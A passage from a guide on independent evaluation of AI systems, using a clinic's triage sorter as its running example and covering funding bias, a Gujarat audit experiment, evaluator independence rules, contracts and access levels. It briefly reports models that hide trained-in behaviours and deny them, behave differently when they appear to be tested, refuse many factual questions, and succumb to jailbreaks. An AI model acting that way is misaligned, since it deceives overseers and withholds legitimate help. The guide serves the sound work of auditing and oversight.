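The last source of bias is the evaluator's need for access. Many commercial models run only on the developer's servers, so an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on companies' infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might put their future access at risk. Even an unpaid evaluator can feel this pressure. The clinic can remove most of it by giving the evaluator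 a copy of its open-weight model to keep.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay outside evaluators comes from an experiment on factory audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. Plants there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. When the experiment took place, each plant studied normally chose and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited in three seasons to measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The report went to the plant and the state regulator.

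Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. Even with these safeguards, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported, judging by what plants paid. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that proper measurement at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300.

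Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
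4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant, divided it by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, and averaged the results for water and air. An auditor could therefore earn the top rate whether they reported high or low pollution, as long as their readings matched the back-check.

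Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some plants under the old system. In 29% of audits there, the auditor had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true share was 59%.

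Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The pollution figure comes from a separate survey about six months after the last audits, so it does not depend on the auditors' readings.

Nine of the 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of the 34 in the second, worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore can't be explained simply by the new system attracting more honest auditors.

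### Which of the four changes worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual changes, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Outside the randomised comparison, Duflo and colleagues found signs that paying for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year. For the other changes, they rely on reasoning about how the parts fit together.

Higher pay alone seems unlikely to have stopped auditors from inventing readings. Taking the measurements cost about 26,000 rupees more per audit than skipping them, while the new fee was 21,000 above the old average. An auditor who didn't expect to be caught therefore still had a financial reason to invent readings. With back-checks on 20% of readings, an auditor who invents ten has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of having none of them checked.

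Back-checks alone would also have been weak, because a reputation for leniency brings in business as long as plants choose their auditors. Random assignment alone would have left auditors' fees too low to pay for the measurements. The results support the combination, so a team that copies only the cheapest part has no evidence that it will get the same benefit.

### From chimneys to models

In Gujarat, the regulator, the plants and the auditors all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results on a similar scale, so the 80% drop in false reports is a poor guide to how much a similar reform would improve model testing. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

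Back-checks should work even better for models than for factories. A plant's emissions can change between the audit and the second visit, but a frozen model can answer the same messages again, and a second evaluator can compare the new answers with the saved ones. However, a back-check can catch false measurements but not a poor choice of what to measure. Gujarat's regulator chose the pollutants in advance, whereas an AI evaluator usually decides what to test. An evaluator who leaves out messages from parents would pass every back-check.

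Random assignment is harder to copy because it needs many evaluators who can do the same job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, describes a field of a few specialised private evaluators, often focused on one kind of risk, and a few government agencies. If only one of them can test a model's knowledge of biology, random assignment is impossible for that test.

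Gujarat's plants also had to submit audits and could lose their electricity for polluting. The truthful reports had an effect because somebody acted on them. A small AI team likewise needs a customer who will read the report before buying, such as the hospital considering the clinic's sorter.

### Independence rules for AI evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI, published the AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum (Transluce, *Governance*). According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the founding members also include METR, RAND and SecureBio, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

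AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. The evaluator needs enough access, computing power and time, and must control the methods and the presentation of the results. The developer may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest.

In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It sets stricter conditions on money: companies should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, no reward may depend on the findings, and funding should continue even if the findings are unflattering. *Frontier AI Auditing* also compares current practice with a more mature system of private and public auditors on nine aspects, including independence.

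On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills into law. SB 813 establishes how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, CIO Dive reported. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), no one may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law.

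| Source of pressure | AEF-1 | The Forum's 2026 letter | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the client | Developer may not control the evaluator's finances | No reward tied to findings; funding survives bad news | Reasonable fee allowed, but no financial interest likely to impair independence |
| Other services | Disclosure of relevant conflicts | No other significant business | No business interest likely to impair independence; no auditing of one's own work |
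| Hopes of a job | Disclosure of staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time | Disclosure and mitigation of conflicts | No job talks during the audit; no one who had a material role in the subject of the audit while working for the client in the past 12 months |
| Shared views | Disclosure of relevant conflicts | Several evaluators with differing viewpoints | Duty of impartial judgement |
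| Access | Enough for the present test | Protection from retaliation | Report must state material gaps in access |

AB 1405's strongest provision restricts auditors from taking jobs with their clients, but legislators weakened it. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version lets an auditor apply for one the day after finishing. The auditor must give the client a report that describes the audit's limits, but does not have to publish it. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the independence rules.

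These rules probably would not apply to the clinic, but it could use them as a checklist. An outside test of how many urgent messages the sorter catches is a covered audit only if the clinic needs it to show compliance with a California law.

### Who has to hire an auditor

AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, but only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. In a White House accord of September 2026, six signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of that year. Neither SB 315 nor the accord covers small teams, so neither requires the clinic's three builders to pay for an outside evaluation. No official body will find them an evaluator either.

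The accord has also raised doubts about the auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Desai (2026) sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, but it also serves Desai's commercial interests, because Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments.

### How evaluators earn their money now

Some evaluators take money from the developers they test. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no funding for other assessments. It states in every public report whether the company funded the work, and it never lets funding depend on the results. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.

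Other evaluators rely largely on charities for funding. A grant is safer than free use of a company's servers in that no AI provider can withdraw it at will, so Adan and colleagues count it as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers.

In a blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that this money often traces back to the AI industry. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures" if oil investors had funded it through a charity.

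Some people involved in the Forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which led to a second post on gaps in the standard, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). AEF-1 has a checklist question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. The question doesn't cover people who recently left the company or hope to join it. According to Bak-Coleman, one person on METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer to the checklist question was still "No".

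Bak-Coleman cites the disclosure section of METR's own report for the talks, so METR did not hide them, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed them. AB 1405 would have barred the evaluator from holding such talks while working on a covered audit.

Medical and scientific journals have stricter customs. PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Under American heart-disease guidelines, a tie to a competitor is also relevant, and a panel member who has one may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns shares in it but does not bar it from doing the work. That matters for Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an assessor in November 2026 and in which Anthropic had invested in 2025. It is unclear whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any say in Goodfire's work.

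Bak-Coleman shows that these ties exist but does not show that any of them changed a finding. The stated concern is structure and public trust, so pointing to individuals' honesty does little to answer the criticism. Still, evaluators need funding, and developers are clients, donors may hold shares, and government agencies answer to politicians. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a forum post, suggests that no evaluator should depend on any single funder and that AI companies should have no seats on evaluators' boards. This would reduce each funder's power, though funders who share the same views could still produce the same blind spots.

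### A clearing house to fund and assign evaluators

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) is the proposal closest to the Gujarat system. It calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit, so developers would no longer choose their own.

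The clearing house would reproduce the random assignment and central payment fairly closely if it assigned auditors by lot or in some other way that developers could not influence. It could also add back-checks, since accreditation shows only that an auditor was competent when examined, and Gujarat's audit firms reported false figures despite being certified.

The opt-in fee is a weakness because a developer that expects a bad report can stay out. In Gujarat, by contrast, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure. A developer might still join if its customers or insurers insisted. Garcia and Siegel Singh also acknowledge that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more open to partisan influence, so a federal clearing house might come under pressure from politicians instead of companies.

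The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more broadly that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects the public. For example, a company could answer complaints about a harmful product with a certificate from an auditor who never tested for that harm.

### What a small client can put in the contract

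The clinic can't set up a clearing house, but the hospital considering the clinic's sorter can do part of that job. The hospital could choose the evaluator, and the clinic's team could pay the hospital a fixed sum to cover the cost. The hospital has good reason to want an accurate evaluation, because its patients will suffer if the sorter misses urgent messages. This arrangement comes close to financial independence as IEEE 1012 defines it.

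If the team has to choose the evaluator, it should first work out what an honest test costs. Reading the 2,400 messages in the clinic's test plan takes 20 hours. Suppose planning, settling doubtful labels and writing the report take another 20. At $100 an hour, the fee should be around $4,000. Someone who offers to do the job for $800 probably doesn't intend to read the messages, like the auditors in Gujarat who charged less than the cost of measuring.

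The team should fix that fee and pay it before the test starts. To guard against careless work, it can have a lawyer or the hospital hold the money and release it to the evaluator when the complete report arrives, whatever the result. The contract should also settle whether the evaluator will get later work, before anyone knows the first result. It could commit the team to using the same evaluator for the next two versions at the same price, or rule out further work for two years. Either way, the $24,000 incentive from the earlier example mostly disappears, because a bad report no longer changes the evaluator's chance of repeat business.

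No part of the payment should depend on whether the sorter passes. Shares, which a young company with little cash may want to offer, reward the evaluator if the product sells. Paying for each fault found creates the opposite bias, since the evaluator could fill the report with trivial faults. The Gujarat bonus avoided both problems by rewarding agreement with a back-check. The clinic could tell the evaluator that a second clinician will relabel a random 480 of the messages, without saying which ones. The relabeling takes about four hours.

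The evaluator also needs the right to publish the full report. The team can have two weeks to correct factual errors and remove patients' details, but it should not be able to delete findings. The contract should let the evaluator disclose who paid. Epoch AI once needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath.

A right to publish also makes it harder for the team to hire several evaluators quietly and show customers only the best report. A sorter that truly catches only 80% of urgent messages has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three separate tests on fresh messages. The team can prevent suspicion by telling the hospital about each evaluation when it signs the evaluator's contract.

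Finally, the evaluator and the team should list every tie between them on a page attached to the report. The list should cover payments and jobs over the past four years, shares held by either side or by close family, current talks about work, other services, free access to software, and friendships. METR's conflict-of-interest policy, quoted by Bak-Coleman, has a useful test for each item: would a reasonable outsider have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published it in full? If the evaluator once shared a flat with the clinic's engineer, the answer is probably yes. The team should then look for another evaluator, or at least let the hospital decide how much the friendship matters.

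## What an outside evaluation can and cannot replace

A fair contract keeps an outside evaluator honest, but the clinic's team still has to decide what to ask for. One evaluator might return a single percentage, while another might return a list of odd messages that the sorter misclassifies. Each would save the team different work.

### Four things an outsider can deliver

| What the outsider delivers | At the clinic | Internal duty it can stand in for | What it leaves open |
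|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed test | The sorter flags 174 of 200 urgent messages | Running and scoring the test | Whether the test asked the right question |
| Open-ended search for faults | Twelve kinds of message that the sorter gets wrong | Testing under adverse conditions | How often such messages arrive |
| Review of the team's own evidence | A critique of the test plan, labels and exclusions | Critical reading by a second person | Whether the evidence is genuine |
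| Audit against a standard | An opinion on whether the team followed its written procedures | Internal audit | Whether the standard covers what matters |

An open-ended search is closest to penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its computer systems. The experts change their approach as they learn, so they can find weaknesses that no fixed test covers. But they pick examples they expect the sorter to get wrong, so the number of failures doesn't measure how often it fails in ordinary use.

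A team can use two separate searches to estimate roughly how many faults remain undiscovered. Suppose the engineer lists 12 kinds of message that the sorter misclassifies, and an outsider who hasn't seen the list finds 10, including 6 of the engineer's 12. If the searches were independent, the outsider probably found about half of all faults, which would make 20 in total. Together they found 16, so about four remain. If some faults are easier for everyone to find, the true number is higher.

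*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the company's models might take harmful actions on their own. It concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR, an outside evaluator. A small team can arrange a similar outside review with few resources, because the reviewer reads the existing evidence instead of repeating the tests.

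An audit can be accurate and still achieve little. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to cover too little to change employers' behaviour much. Similarly, a clinic could pass an accurate audit of its record-keeping while its sorter still missed heart attacks.

### What an evaluator can conclude from different access

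*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what they know about it and how long they have. An evaluator with a complete copy of a model may still learn little in three days. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

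With black-box access, the evaluator can only send messages and read the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence of how the system behaves. At the clinic, this access is enough to measure sensitivity on new messages. If the evaluator sends 300 randomly chosen messages and sees no serious errors, the true rate of such errors is probably below 1%. But the evaluator can't tell whether the team will deploy the same version or how many tests the team ran before it got its earlier score.

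With the sorter's prompt, threshold and test history, the evaluator can find unreported test runs and check that the tested version is the one in use. If the evaluator also has the numerical score that the sorter gives each message before labeling it, they can calculate how many urgent messages the clinic would catch, and how many false alarms it would get, at any threshold. Labels alone give the sensitivity at only one threshold.

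An evaluator who has the model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it without the team watching, retrain it or examine its internal calculations. An evaluator who has the training data can search them for test messages and for patients who appear in both the training and test sets, and can count how many messages came from parents. These checks are probably more useful to the clinic than studying the weights.

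Files may show that the nurse relabelled three missed messages, but not that the nurse knew the model had missed them, so an evaluator has to ask. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents can be as useless to them as none. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs someone to match each role on the development team. To match the clinic's engineer, nurse and manager, the audit team would need to know machine learning, medical triage and how the clinic handles its messages, and one outsider will seldom know all three.

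### Does more access help auditors find more?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need more access to a model than the ability to query it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since measured, in *AuditBench*, how much various tools help in an audit. They produced 56 versions of an open-weight language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

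| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that writes varied openings for the target to answer from | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that writes varied raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The tools that read or changed the models' internals did worse overall than the best tools that used only inputs and outputs. Even when a tool could provide useful evidence, the agent sometimes neglected the tool, couldn't separate signal from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion.

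Deeper access may still be useful. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a human specialist might make better use of the internal evidence. The experiment also tested only whether the agent could identify a hidden behaviour, not whether an evaluator could find discarded test runs in logs or leakage in training data, which matter more to the clinic. The two best tools needed more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window gives. A team with a limited budget should therefore give its evaluator that control and enough time for many varied queries before paying for a study of the model's internals.

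The results also show that a clean report can leave considerable doubt. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and hires an auditor who finds such faults 35.5% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to 39%. If the auditor catches 58% of such faults, it falls to 30%. Real auditors may do much better or worse, since success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. The best tool found 86.6% of behaviours in one group of models, but its advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared in the group that was hardest to audit.

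### Assurance levels and their prices

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader can have in an audit of a leading AI company. It describes its price estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Access | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions and some internal information | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
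| 2, moderate | Months | About $1 million or more | Some model internals, sample logs, internal documents and interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

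A level 1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. Only at level 2, where the auditor reruns some of the company's tests and reads its records, can the auditor detect cherry-picked results, the main fault of honest builders. By January 2026, evaluators had carried out only a few level 1 assessments, and the authors considered level 4 infeasible.

The clinic can get some of what level 2 offers without spending a million dollars. A large AI company has many models and hundreds of staff, while the clinic has one sorter and three builders. An outsider could interview all three builders in an afternoon and read the complete test log the next day. The paper also warns that a level 1 audit of one product reveals little about the company as a whole, but it makes an exception for a company that does almost nothing else.

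### Routes open to a small team

The clinic figures below are rough estimates. Those for the exchange and the paid assessor are based on 40 hours of outside work at $100 an hour, the same hours and rate used for the fee in the clinic's contract.

| Route | Cost | Time | Independence | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark run by others | Little or nothing | Days to weeks | High, unless the team picks the benchmark after seeing scores | Low, because the items come from elsewhere |
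| Academic partner | Mainly the team's time | Often months | Good if the partner may publish bad results | Potentially high |
| Exchange with another team | About 40 hours of work for the other team | Weeks | Moderate, since each team judges the other | Moderate |
| Paid assessor | About $4,000 | Weeks, once the messages are in | Depends on the contract | As deep as the access allows |
| Rewards for fault reports | Whatever the team offers, plus time to check reports | Continuous | High | Unpredictable |

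A public benchmark is useful mainly for choosing which open-weight model to adapt. An academic partner can study the clinic's own messages but will want a publishable result, and a finding that the sorter works about as well as expected may not be one. The clinic and the partner should agree on publication before the test, as the clinic would with a paid assessor. They should also allow time to get permission to use patient data.

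The specialists who test the leading models are unlikely to take the clinic as a client. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts their number at a few hundred full-time staff in total and says they choose projects partly by how risky the system is and how much they expect to learn from it. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, which adds to the demand for these specialists.

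Government institutes have similar priorities. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but governments tend to concentrate on national security and other national priorities. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) cites nine case studies from other industries in which public bodies were more involved where risks were high and information was sensitive. The US government's voluntary review reportedly covers the most advanced closed models that pose national security risks (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Even companies that work with open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit them. A sorter for one clinic would almost certainly not qualify for review.

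Other assessors do work with smaller companies. Chiodo's 30 or so clients must include many companies outside the handful at the frontier. Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, so a small team can't easily look up what others paid. For the clinic, a second clinician and a statistician would probably be more useful than an organisation that specialises in bioweapons or deception, and would be much easier to hire.

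### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results together that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its own models' safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public interface, so it did not need their weights.

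OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, both Claude models kept a password secret in every trial, as did o3. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting "jailbreaks", prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers.

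Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly in Anthropic's tests, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, such as making drugs. Neither company found a seriously misaligned model, meaning one that pursued aims its developer did not intend.

OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, though a company has some incentive to say so. The clearer benefit was that Anthropic tested situations OpenAI had not prioritised, including whistleblowing.

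The exchange also shows how an outsider's tests can mislead. OpenAI had developed some of its prompts by attacking its own models and then replayed them on Claude. Claude might have done well because the prompts targeted another model's weaknesses. It might also have weaknesses that OpenAI never looked for. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models seemed worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. OpenAI warned against sweeping comparisons because each company knew its own models better.

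Anthropic's scoring may also have been biased, because Claude models did much of it and AI judges tend to favour models that resemble them. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, o3 still came out better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, which makes the result more convincing than a win for Claude would have been.

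Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* points out that Anthropic's tests did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI had released by the time the results appeared. Anyone choosing a model that week could read an outside assessment of the older models but not of GPT-5.

### Could two small teams copy the exchange?

OpenAI found the tests "straightforward to run", and two small teams could probably manage something similar. Suppose a team in another city has built its own message sorter for a clinic there. Each team sends the other its model and tests the one it receives on messages from its own clinic, labeled by its own clinicians. Neither team has to send patient messages anywhere, and each learns how its sorter handles messages from another clinic's patients.

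A bad result would be hard to interpret, however. If the sorter catches 87% of urgent messages at home and 75% in the other city, the home test may have made the sorter look better than it is, or patients in the other city may write differently. The teams can partly separate these explanations by running both sorters on both sets of messages. If both do much worse on the other city's messages, those messages are probably harder.

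Even when the messages stay at the clinic, the adapted sorter might reveal something a patient wrote, because a language model can reproduce text from its training data. The other team should therefore run it on a computer under the clinic's control or accept the same privacy duties as the clinic. The teams should also agree in writing on what each may keep, when it must delete the model and whether it may use anything it learns in its own product.

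Such an agreement should also cover what happens in a dispute. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a repost of a press report, says that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon after the tests in a disagreement over terms of use. Relations evidently did not break down permanently, because The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes a further agreement the two companies nearly made.

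When two small teams evaluate each other's models, mutual leniency is a more likely problem than open conflict. Each team knows that a harsh draft may draw a harsh one in return, so both can gain by treating the other's doubtful cases generously, even without agreeing to. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, so each also had a reason to find faults in the other's models. Both published unflattering results, which is some evidence against leniency, but readers can't know which tests either company decided not to run.

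The teams can agree on the tests and pass marks in advance, then send their finished reports to someone on neither team, who releases both at once. This prevents either team from softening or sharpening its report in response to the other's. If a third team is available, the three can test in a ring, with the first testing the second, the second testing the third, and the third testing the first. No team then judges the team that judges it, so a favour is harder to return.

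### The case for fault reports from anyone

A planned evaluation, whether by a partner or a paid assessor, involves few people. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, MIT researcher Shayne Longpre (2025) argues that this leaves too much untested. Longpre praises companies' internal testers but notes that about a billion people use these systems, in many more languages than the testers are likely to speak. Doctors, lawyers, journalists and ordinary users will notice faults the testers would not think to look for, and outsiders are also more independent. Longpre wants their reports to complement internal testing rather than replace it.

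People who find a security hole in software can already report it through an established channel, often with legal protection and sometimes for a reward. Google paid $12 million in such rewards in one year. In April 2025, Longpre found few such arrangements for most other faults in AI systems. People who discovered a fault tended to keep quiet, email a single company or post it on social media. Longpre's group therefore proposed a standard reporting form and a way to send each report to every developer it might concern, since a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may also defeat those of others.

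The clinic can set up a small version in a day. The nurses' screen could have a button that sends a report with the sorter's version number, its answer, the answer the nurse expected and a short explanation. The team can promise in writing that nobody will get into trouble for an honest report. If it offers money, it should pay more for faults that could do more harm, or it may receive many reports of minor faults such as spelling mistakes. When a fault comes from the underlying open-weight model, the team should also tell that model's developer, because other clinics may have built on it.

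Fault reports can't replace a planned test. They don't measure how often a fault occurs, and few reports may mean only that few people are looking. Patients whose urgent messages sat unread may never learn that a sorter was involved.

Another objection to relying on outsiders is that their findings arrive late. A user's report comes after release, when the fault may already have hurt someone. Evaluators who test before release often get only days, and what they test may differ from what people later use. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes developers changing models during an evaluation, and notes that even a new tool or a looser filter can change how a system behaves. Outsiders also know less about the setting where a system is used. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* says outside assessment reduces conflicts of interest and brings in more perspectives, but adds that it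 is hard to foresee how people will use a system in each place.

A model may behave differently for evaluators. Krywko reports an experiment by the evaluator Transluce in which models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average. The clinic's evaluator can reduce this problem by sending ordinary patient messages with nothing to mark them as a test.

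The developer causes much of the lateness. The clinic can freeze its sorter and give the evaluator a month with it before launch, which few leading AI companies do. Lack of local knowledge is harder to fix. An outsider may not know that parents write on their children's phones or that the clinic closes early on Fridays, and so depends on the team that built the sorter for such facts. Interviewing a receptionist who did not help build it would reduce that dependence.

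### After the clinic's report arrives

Suppose the clinic hires an outside evaluator to carry out its test plan. The sorter flags 174 of the 200 urgent messages, or 87%, and raises few enough false alarms, so it passes. The evaluator also reports that the sorter caught only 12 of the 20 urgent messages from parents, compared with 162 of the other 180, or 90%.

With 20 messages, the true sensitivity for parents could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Even the top of that range is below the 85% that the clinic requires overall. The evaluator could report this only because the team had asked for separate results for parents in the plan. Otherwise, the report might have given only the overall figure of 87%, which meets the requirement. Only the clinic can decide which patients it is least willing to fail, though an outside evaluator can suggest questions.

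The clinic also has to decide what to do about the result. The medical director could release the sorter anyway, because a nurse reads every message by evening. The engineer could retrain it with more messages from parents. Or the manager could add a box to the message form that says "I am writing for a child" and send those messages straight to the nurse. The last option is the quickest, and the team could still quote 90% for the remaining messages as long as it says which ones the sorter no longer handles. But some parents will not remember to tick the box, so the team would have to check how many forget.

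The evaluator can recommend one of these options but can't make the clinic adopt it. Before the report arrives, the team should decide who must answer each finding and by what date, as it would with an internal reviewer.

If the engineer retrains the model, version 1.1 will need another test on new messages for a fair score, because the engineer has now read version 1.0's failures. The old 2,400 messages are still useful for a quick check. If version 1.1 misses ten urgent messages that version 1.0 caught, the engineer has broken something and can fix it before anyone pays for another test. If version 1.1 does well, the team knows only that it is worth testing on new messages.

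Collecting another 2,400 messages takes two months, so the clinic can run at most six full tests a year. If the engineer releases a new version every month, at least half will go into use without a full test. The team could instead save up its improvements and release two versions a year, each with an outside test, for about $8,000. Urgent repairs can't wait for that schedule, so for those the team could rerun the old messages, have a second clinician read a sample of the changed answers, and tell the hospital that the last outside report no longer fully applies.

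The evaluator can help by listing the conditions under which the report remains valid: the hash of the model's files, the prompt, the threshold, the message form and the kinds of patient in the test. If the clinic starts taking messages from a nursing home, checking the hash won't reveal that the patients have changed, so somebody at the clinic has to notice.

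## How much independence teams of one to ten can reach

An outside evaluator might test the clinic's sorter twice a year, while the engineer may change it every month. To test the versions in between, the team has to rely on its three people and anyone else who can spare an hour. Small accounting offices also have too few people to check each other's work, so accountants have developed substitutes called compensating controls. Most of these carry over to model testing.

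### What accountants do when they can't split duties

Even public companies often have too few people to separate duties. Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, examined 261 companies that had reported at least one serious weakness in their accounting controls. Failure to separate duties was one of the common weaknesses, and companies with poor controls had generally committed too few resources to them.

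GAO's 2025 *Federal Internal Control Standards* let US agencies use other controls where they can't separate duties. The standards distinguish preventive controls, which stop an error before it happens, from detective controls, which find it afterwards. GAO wants managers to consider prevention first because it is generally cheaper. Where they can't prevent an error, they should make detection stronger and faster. At the clinic, requiring a medical director to approve each release is a preventive control. Having a nurse read every message by evening is a detective control, and it protects patients only because it finds errors within hours, whereas a monthly review would find a missed heart attack weeks too late.

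Compensating controls mostly detect errors after they occur. The University of Florida's *Compensating Controls*, a guide for its departments, calls them a "last resort" because investigating and repairing an error takes more work than preventing it.

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission is a group of American accounting associations whose framework many companies follow. It suggests four checks that managers of small organisations can use as substitutes for separating duties. They can read detailed reports of transactions, check a selection against the original documents, count the assets and compare them with the books, and review or redo the reconciliations. In each case the manager examines the underlying material instead of a summary.

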